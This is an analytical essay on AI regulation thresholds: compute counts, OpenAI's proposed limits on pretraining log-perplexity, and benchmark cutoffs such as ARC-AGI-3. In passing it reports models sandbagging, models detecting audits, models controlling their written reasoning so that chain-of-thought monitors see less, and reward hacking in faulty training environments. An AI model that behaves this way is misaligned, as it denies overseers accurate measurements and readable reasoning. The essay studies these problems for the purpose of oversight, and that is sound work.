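Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. The model counts rely on such estimates when a developer doesn't publish a figure, so some of the models counted as above 10^26 may be below it. The forecast for 2028 is also less reliable, because a company that can train a leading model with fewer operations may spend its extra compute on experiments or on serving customers. This affects the forecast for 10^25 less than the one for 10^26, since a leading model's training compute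 would have to drop much more to fall below 10^25.

Whether the growing number of models above 10^25 operations is a fault depends on what the threshold is meant to identify. If the EU cares about whether a model can cause serious harm, and models trained with 10^25 operations could do so in 2023, then models trained with as many operations in 2026 probably can too. The threshold then produces few false alarms, and its main fault is that it is too high to catch efficient models that can do the same harm with less compute. But the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model that barely passes 10^25 in 2026 may be far behind those, so by that definition the threshold can be too low, and it produces more false alarms every year.

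The low figures also matter for proposed international agreements to limit AI, some of which would have inspectors monitor every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN reads Kaplan's figure as bad news for such plans, because it suggests that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough. In a reply, the forum user Vladimir_Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with the strongest Claude models having used more than 10^26, and guesses that matching one of them would still take about that much even with the latest methods. These are an outsider's guesses, made the day after Kaplan's article appeared. Both accept that better algorithms reduce the compute required, but they disagree about how much time the inspectors would have.

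### Hooker's critique and the case for a filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker published the most prominent critique of compute thresholds, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in July 2024. Hooker argued that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models increasingly outperform much larger ones, and better data, fine-tuning and longer inference all improve a model without adding much to its training compute. Hooker also pointed out that no deployed model had yet reached the American threshold of 10^26. The threshold therefore did not address any risks from current models. Setting it for future risks required predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, and researchers have a poor record of making such predictions.

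One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperformed the following year. Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and the small Llama on about 15 trillion, so their training took roughly 3.8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^23 operations respectively. Llama was 22 times smaller but used only about five times less compute. Some of the evidence that small models can beat large ones is therefore evidence that parameter counts are a much worse proxy than training compute. Still, a fivefold reduction in compute in under a year is a serious problem for a fixed compute threshold, even if Falcon was inefficient for its time.

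Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had given much of the answer two months earlier in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They call compute the most suitable metric currently available for finding models that deserve further scrutiny, but they don't claim that it measures risk well enough to decide what precautions a model needs. In their view, a regulator should use compute as a first filter and then look more closely at the models it picks out. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, takes the same position and adds that the law should include a way to update the threshold.

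The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Hooker wanted thresholds that change over time and a score that combines several measures of risk, and LawAI accepts that fixed numbers are particularly likely to become obsolete. They disagree about whether compute, despite its faults, should decide which models get a closer look. Governor Newsom sided with the critics when he vetoed SB 1047, asking whether the law should instead evaluate a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that a regime without compute thresholds would be too burdensome to be practical and would punish startups, since officials can't evaluate actual risks without first choosing which systems to evaluate.

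*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal critique, warns that more efficient designs may make compute definitions unsustainable. It lists other ways to tell models apart, including revenue, number of users, type of use and benchmark scores, but a regulator can't observe any of these before training. Revenue and number of users are also poor guides to the danger of a model that a small group trains and uses in private.

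The filter argument works well for false alarms, which do little harm if crossing the threshold leads only to a closer look, but much less well for misses, because models below the threshold are never examined at a later stage. Drift adds to the misses every year. When Heim and Koessler wrote, supporters could assume that the most capable models would also be those trained with the most compute, so a threshold near the top would at least catch the leaders. At 10^26, that assumption no longer holds for most of the models that one leading developer released this year.

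A threshold of 10^25 probably still works as a filter, although Kaplan's figure gives only an upper limit and some of the smaller Claude models could fall below that line too. The EU's threshold is therefore a better filter than California's for now, but crossing it triggers much more than a closer look. California's threshold misses leading models, but its duties are light enough to impose on many more. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, it would cover perhaps 65 models instead of a handful, and for most of them the extra work would be writing and publishing a report.

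## Prediction error as a limit on AI development

A compute threshold counts the operations used in training, so it misses improvements that get more ability out of the same number of operations. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on a trained model's error in predicting text. That error falls whether a developer buys more chips or finds a better method. But it doesn't change when a developer improves the model after pretraining, and much recent progress has come from that stage.

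### Log-perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". To calculate *log-perplexity*, one does this for each token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

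L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

where n is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model was sure of adds nothing to the sum. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Lower is therefore better, and the risky side of a limit on L is below it. Perplexity itself is e^L. When L is 0.69 the perplexity is 2, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

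Researchers also call L *pretraining loss*, because pretraining consists of reducing it. They measure it on text the model didn't train on, because the model could do well on its training text from memory.

Suppose a new method lets a developer reach an L of 0.90 with a third of the operations. The compute count would fall, but a limit on L would apply equally to the old model and the new one, and the regulator wouldn't need to know how fast algorithmic efficiency was improving. The gains left out of a compute count can be large. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and data of different years from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data brought a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

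Some evidence also suggests that loss is a good guide to ability. Du (2024) found that it predicted performance on 12 sets of tasks regardless of the model's size or the amount of training data. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a particular level. A compute threshold could also be set where abilities appear, but that point would move as methods improved.

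### OpenAI's proposal

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. For instance, a model with an L of 0.69 could in principle store a text in about one bit per token. On this view, new and surprising abilities come mainly from better compression, and perplexity is the natural measure to track.

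He published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-4o's figure was 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 0.761. A model that OpenAI had not released by November reached 0.732.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects models in that range to be harder to audit and better at detecting tests. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a person or another model read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers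 would then set a new limit and a new condition for passing it.

The range from 0.70 to 0.68 is a forecast, and Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be. When critics raised difficulties, several OpenAI employees replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal yet. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, didn't give a number either when they called on 30 November for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

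Both proposals are part of a debate about *pacing*, deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced models so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and on 30 November he announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

It isn't clear how anyone would choose the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value of L. Du's thresholds came from models that researchers had already tested. A limit below the loss of any existing model would be a guess, as the American threshold of 10^26 operations was in 2023. Tying each limit to progress in monitoring helps a little, because developers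 can define that progress without knowing which abilities to expect.

### How fast is the error falling?

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, analysed OpenAI's figures two days after they appeared. Its analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

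The difference matters a lot for anyone planning a limit. At the faster rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, and to 0.68 in about four months. At the older rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half.

A few months of data is not much to extrapolate from, and the break may have an ordinary cause. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model that Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied its accumulated research and then used computing power it previously couldn't use, its loss would have dropped steeply for a while and then more slowly. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim that it is definitely true.

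Anthropic's figures give some support to this reading. Kaplan published them in December in reply to Pachocki, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reproduced many of them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss of Anthropic's models fell by 0.029 in the 14 months from February 2025 to April 2026, and by another 0.025 in the seven months to November, a monthly rate about 1.7 times as fast. The second figure includes an unreleased model, and the acceleration would be smaller without it. A general breakthrough in pretraining would probably have had a larger effect at both companies.

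OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. This could happen if newer models train more heavily on code, because they would then improve faster at predicting code than other things. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but doesn't rule it out.

Ivanov checked the point about code in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 open-weight reasoning models. He measured their log-perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and his main findings didn't depend on which one he used. This makes the choice of code a smaller worry, though it can't show whether OpenAI's sample was large enough.

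### Whose tokens, and which text?

David Manheim, who co-wrote the taxonomy of Goodhart effects, raised a more basic problem on the day the proposal appeared. He notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, because each company has a different *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. Smaller tokens are easier to guess, so the average error per token is lower even if the model understands the text no better.

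Suppose two models read the same text. The first model's tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens, and its log-perplexity is 0.90 per token. The second model's tokenizer cuts it into 350 tokens, and its log-perplexity is 0.70 per token. The first model predicts the text better, because its total error is 250 × 0.90 = 225, while the second model's is 350 × 0.70 = 245. But the second model has the lower per-token figure and would already have reached Pachocki's range, so a limit on that figure would stop the second model's developer instead of the first's.

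The usual correction is to divide the total by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

L per byte = L × (number of tokens / number of bytes).

If the text is 1,250 bytes long, the first model scores 225 / 1,250 = 0.180 and the second scores 0.196, which puts them in the right order. OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that such an adjustment wasn't hard. He accepts that the proposal allows one, but objects that other developers shouldn't have to argue for a correction to get a fair rule.

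The same problem may affect OpenAI's own chart. The company switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens that are each harder to predict, so an uncorrected chart would understate the progress made before 2026. The switch came almost two years before the break that METR found, so it couldn't have caused the break, but it could have exaggerated the contrast between progress before and after.

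Dividing by bytes still leaves open which text to use. *PALOMA* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark built around this problem, because a body of test text contains many kinds of language and a model's perplexity on one kind may not carry over to another. Ivanov found something similar on a small scale, with results on individual datasets correlating less reliably than results on his three larger mixes. Patel and Han had trained their models on different data, so they compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, and accepted noisier results. Companies also train on different data, and Patel and Han estimate that data has contributed most of the progress.

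Published figures show that two companies' scales can differ widely. Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's measure. On OpenAI's scale, that figure would mean the model was already far past Pachocki's range, which nobody believes. A common limit would require measuring every model on the same text and in the same unit. OpenAI's private code can't be that text unless the company shares it, and public texts tend to end up in training data. An independent body could keep a secret collection of texts and test every developer's model on it, but someone would still have to decide how much of the collection should be code, fiction or Chinese.

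### Equal error, unequal ability

The first of Kaplan's three objections to using loss as a limit is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. To show this, he compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss differently, so loss can only be compared between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
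|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models normally gain 16.6 points a year, so this was more than a year's progress. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

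Under a limit on loss, then, developers could substitute reinforcement learning for pretraining. Pretraining still matters, and the strongest models in the table also have the lowest loss. But most of a single company's progress over a year or two can come from elsewhere. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the company's pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. According to 机器之心, METR likewise found that the capability index hadn't sped up as much as the fall in loss in 2026.

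Ivanov estimates how much a limit on loss would slow progress. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's index score from its release date and its log-perplexity, corrected for the tokenizer. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about 52% of that pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) continued without any improvement in prediction.

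If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, which Ivanov points out might still be worthwhile. He is unsure whether the result does carry over, especially once a limit is in force. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and people into everything else, so progress at a fixed loss would probably be faster than it was before the limit.

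### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise their measured loss while giving up almost nothing, so the limit would be easy to game, as Goodhart's law predicts. Customers aren't paying for low pretraining loss, and a company's own staff don't rely on it. A developer could change how training slows down towards the end of pretraining, add other objectives alongside prediction, or let the format of the test text differ from what the model is used to. Each of these can raise the measured loss without weakening the final product after reinforcement learning.

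The developer needn't intend to cheat, because engineers, who now work on small reductions in loss, would have no reason to under a limit. By contrast, a developer who wants a low score on a capability index has to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

Changing a model's confidence is another way to change its loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one, because a more confident model must also be right more often to get a lower perplexity. Suppose a model choosing between two answers gives its choice a probability of 0.75 and is right 75% of the time. Its average loss is 0.56. A second model that gives its choice a probability of 0.95 and is right 80% of the time has a loss of 0.64, so it would appear further from the limit despite being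 more accurate. An inspector could correct for simple overconfidence by rescaling the probabilities, but would have to anticipate each such trick. Ivanov gives the absurd example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however able it is.

Opinions differ on how serious this is. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Manheim's post, thinks it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Manheim thinks pretraining perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though he agrees that a developer could trivially sabotage it on a known dataset. They may mostly be thinking of different developers, since a company that resents the limit would probably sabotage the measure, but one that agreed to it voluntarily and lets outsiders inspect its training might not.

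### Would a limit on loss make AI safer?

The third objection is that the limit could push developers towards more dangerous methods. Kaplan expects that if pretraining is capped, developers will apply very heavy reinforcement learning to smaller and cheaper pretrained models, or move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning. If one of them awards points incorrectly, a model can learn to raise its score in ways its developers never wanted, and some recent incidents involved faulty environments.

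As evidence, Kaplan gives results from four Claude models that went through the same round of later training. An automated audit scored each model for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. On this measure, the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. His explanation is that they generalise more easily from training meant to align them.

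That is weak support for the objection. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, as Kaplan acknowledges, so its good behaviour may partly have been a response to the audit. Since all four went through the same later training, the comparison doesn't show what happens when a developer gives a small model much more reinforcement learning than it gives a large one. The concern about faulty environments seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on these scores.

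Pachocki's concern, by contrast, is a reason to limit pretraining. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan grants this, and notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning somewhat less legible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan answers that the models used as monitors would also get stronger. They might, but a better monitor doesn't help much if the reasoning never appears in the text. So a limit on pretraining could preserve monitors' ability to read a model's reasoning, while encouraging a kind of training that makes oversight more necessary.

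Developers could also use the waiting time to find better methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) repeats this point from Anthropic's reply. It adds that Pachocki himself thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Stein-Perlman similarly objects to any limit on the models themselves, because research would continue and progress could jump when the limit ends. He would rather cap the compute that companies use, or make them wait before deploying new models.

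### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep the measure as an early warning. He calls it an excellent research tool, because it lets developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he thinks it now reflects ability far better than total training compute does. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when they can still decide not to go on. He would also track a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far humans remain involved in that research.

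Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* addresses some of the same questions. It proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee the actions of AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. These measures relate more directly than log-perplexity to the fear of many supporters of pacing that AI will come to improve itself without effective human control, but they are harder to define. For example, two companies could easily disagree about whether a researcher who approves an AI's plan in ten seconds has remained involved.

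Much would therefore depend on who does the measuring. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who would work inside the company with access similar to its staff's. They could test unreleased models, which matters because in November both companies had models stronger than any they had released. Kaplan also supports a cooling-off period, in which a company would wait a number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities. Evaluators could run their tests during that time, and no developer could shorten it by making its model look worse at predicting text.

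## Benchmark scores as cutoffs

A benchmark score reflects everything that went into a model, including the reinforcement learning that pretraining loss leaves out. EU law already gives scores a role. Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) bases the systemic-risk category on high-impact capabilities, which regulators should judge with tools "including indicators and benchmarks". When the Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold, it must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII. The list, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, covers parameters, data and compute, then benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities. Neither text names a test or a score. Recital 111 (on the European Commission's site) adds only that benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's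 capabilities and risk.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed a way to fill that gap. A regulator would run each model on several general tests, such as MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It would combine the scores using principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combination that accounts for most of the differences between models, and base the threshold on the score of a reference model it chose. A related EU-published study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes adding tests for particular dangers such as cyberattacks, which it describes as still in development.

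### Saturation

*Saturation* occurs when the models of interest all score near a benchmark's maximum, so their scores no longer distinguish them well. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize, rose through the benchmark's whole useful range in eight months. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The best model at the launch in March 2026 scored 0.3%, according to an early leaderboard reposted on Elektrine.

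| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

If a regulator had set a cutoff of 80% in March, using whichever setup gave the higher score, no model on ARC Prize's results list would have crossed it until September. By 17 November six releases had crossed it, all with scores between 96% and 100%. The regulator would have known that all six exceeded the cutoff, but very little about which was the most capable.

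The older ARC-AGI-1 is even less informative. Ten releases on the same list all scored 98.5% on it. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored only 35% on ARC-AGI-3, far below GPT-6 Astra even on Astra's worse setup.

Test designers find saturation hard to predict. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected models to keep needing more moves than people to solve a game. But ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

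A benchmark cutoff can also end up covering systems it wasn't meant for. ARC Prize runs a competition with an 85% cutoff on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Last year's winner scored 24%, but this year four teams passed 85%, the best with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Their programs are open source and run offline. A prize can close once somebody wins it, but a law with the same cutoff would now apply to these programs, which were built for a puzzle contest and presumably aren't dangerous.

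### Contaminated and faulty tests

*Contamination* happens when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers. In SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of programming ability, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and their fixes are checked automatically. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, withdrew its support in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI found that some of the problems had been in models' training data and that many of the checks it audited rejected correct fixes.

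Faulty checks lower scores, while memorisation raises them. Suppose the checks for a fifth of the problems reject correct fixes. A model that has never seen the benchmark can then score about 80% at most, however good it is, and one that scores 90% has probably memorised answers that the faulty checks accept. A cutoff of 85% would therefore pick out models that have memorised answers to the test.

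To guard against contamination, ARC Prize's testing policy keeps some tasks private and requires companies not to retain them after testing. ARC Prize also compares scores on public and private tasks, and plans a new version of the test roughly every year. It still calls the tasks it uses for leading models "semi-private", because it has to send them to the companies' own servers and accepts that some may leak.

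Contamination mostly causes false alarms for a regulator. The regulator is more likely to miss a capable model if the developer makes it do badly on purpose. Kaplan points out that such a developer has to sell a worse product or lie, but this is only a partial answer because a model might do badly only on the official test. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore include measures against deliberate underperformance. A model may also underperform without the developer being responsible. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz (2026) warns users about *sandbagging*, in which a model does worse than it could.

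### One model, two scores

In ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with an adapted one. The same model would fall below an 80% cutoff on the standard setup and above it on the adapted one.

The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what earlier information the model can use. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

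OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history. ARC Prize replied that standard conditions made comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize began publishing both kinds of score. OpenAI then used the higher score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

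The setup can change which model scores higher. Mowshowitz's earlier review of Claude Fable 5.2 gives it 79% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's results list has Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, behind GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. The list shows only one score per model and doesn't identify the setup used.

A model's score also depends on how long it reasons. The table gives ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra at each level of reasoning effort, with the cost of each run rounded to the nearest $100.

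| Effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost, standard setup | Cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

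On the standard setup, the score depends heavily on effort, but more effort does not always raise it. The model did better with no reasoning than with a little. The maximum setting was also the cheapest, so a regulator who capped spending at $30,000 per run to prevent extravagant effort would have excluded every setting except the maximum.

The standard setup is probably best for comparing companies. A regulator worried about danger should care more about what people can do with the model, and the adapted setup is closer to that. But a developer who wants to avoid a legal duty would prefer the standard setup, the reverse of OpenAI's position in July. Users may also build a stronger setup than either. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code in a third harness, the model wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for individual games.

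### Right once or right every time

Most benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds on a single try, but some uses need it to succeed every time. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try and its errors are independent, its chance of succeeding k times in a row is p^k. With p at 97%, the chance of five successes in a row is 86%, so the model would pass a 90% cutoff for single tries but fail the same cutoff for five in a row. Real errors tend to recur on the same questions, so the formula is only a rough guide.

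A single cutoff can't guard well against both rare successes and rare failures. Sometimes one success is enough to do harm, and someone using a model to break into computers can often try again after a failure. If p is the chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that scores 5% on a benchmark has a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 tries. For a model that controls a power station, the regulator should worry instead about the one failure in a hundred.

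### Joining tests on one scale

A capability index gets around the limited range of each benchmark by combining many. Ho and colleagues use a version of *item response theory*, a method for comparing people who have sat different exams. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

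Saturation follows from the formula. Suppose α is 2. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of ability raises the score to 88%, another to 98%, and a third to 99.8%. The third unit adds less than two points, although ability has improved as much as with the first. A cutoff near 50% therefore distinguishes models much better than one near 95%.

Overlap between tests keeps the index useful for longer. Suppose an old model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model on the medium benchmark and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark connect all three, so the index can compare the new model with older ones that were never tested on the hard benchmark. When the easy benchmark saturates, the index remains almost as useful, as long as someone keeps adding harder benchmarks.

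A model's score on a capability index depends on which tests go into the index. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI says its main limitation was finding benchmarks that span enough generations of models, and that it would like more from outside programming and mathematics. Companies also calculate their own versions of the index. Anthropic's puts Claude Fable 5.2 three points above GPT-6.2 Astra, while Epoch AI's original scores the two equally, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI uses a third version in its safety report on the new model. A law that defined its threshold only as "178 points on the capability index" would cover Fable 5.2 under one version but might not under another.

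The uncertainty in top models' scores is large compared with the gaps between them. Epoch AI's figures from December 2025 put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 (interval 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 at 152.0 (interval 149.0 to 157.0). Both intervals extend further above the score than below it, probably because few tests were hard enough to measure how good these models were. A cutoff of 150 would have fallen inside the intervals of seven models, and only Gemini 3 Pro's interval was entirely above it. Old, weak models have much wider intervals, but regulators are unlikely to set a cutoff near their scores.

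Even an exact index would reduce a model's uneven abilities to one number. The alignment part of SemiAnalysis's GDPx benchmark rewards a model for asking permission before acting and for not leaking personal data. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on it and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%, though the two are level on Epoch AI's index. Mowshowitz, who considers Astra badly aligned, doubts that the test measures what it should. Either way, two models with the same index score can behave very differently.

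A more basic objection is that nobody knows what a one-point difference in score means. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on measurement, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. This is a serious problem for claims about how fast AI is improving. It matters less for a single cutoff, which requires only that the ranking be right. It would matter again if a regulator raised the cutoff by 20 points and expected this to add as much risk as the previous 20 points did.

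### Longer tasks, wider margins

METR measures ability in a unit that is easier to understand, the time a task takes people. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to 50%, called the model's *time horizon*. Ho and colleagues found that their index predicted time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 is a perfect fit). SWE-bench Verified alone had a negative R², so guessing the average would have worked better.

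But this measure, too, is running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That result wouldn't settle whether the model was above or below a hypothetical legal threshold of 40 hours, a full working week. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set contained few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. Measuring the times properly would mean paying experts to spend days or weeks on each task.

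Equal proportional increases in task time may not be equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

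In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

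These tasks are probably closer to what matters for automating AI research, where someone has to choose which question to pursue. They would be hard to use in a law, though, because graders might disagree. Another group of researchers might have found one of those AI-designed tests useful, whereas two inspectors who use a program to check whether code works should get the same result. But developers can also use automatic checks as rewards in reinforcement learning, so scores on checkable tasks may rise faster than general ability. A regulator may have to choose between a test that is easy to apply and one that better measures the ability of concern.

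### What a cutoff would have to specify

Suppose a regulator still wants a cutoff of 80% on a test like ARC-AGI-3. To give one answer per model, the rule would need to settle at least the following:

- which version of the test counts, and who keeps its tasks secret
- which setup to use, or whether the higher of two scores counts
- how much reasoning, money and how many tries the model may use
- how far a score may be from 80% before the result is clear
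- when a new test replaces this one, and how to carry the cutoff over.

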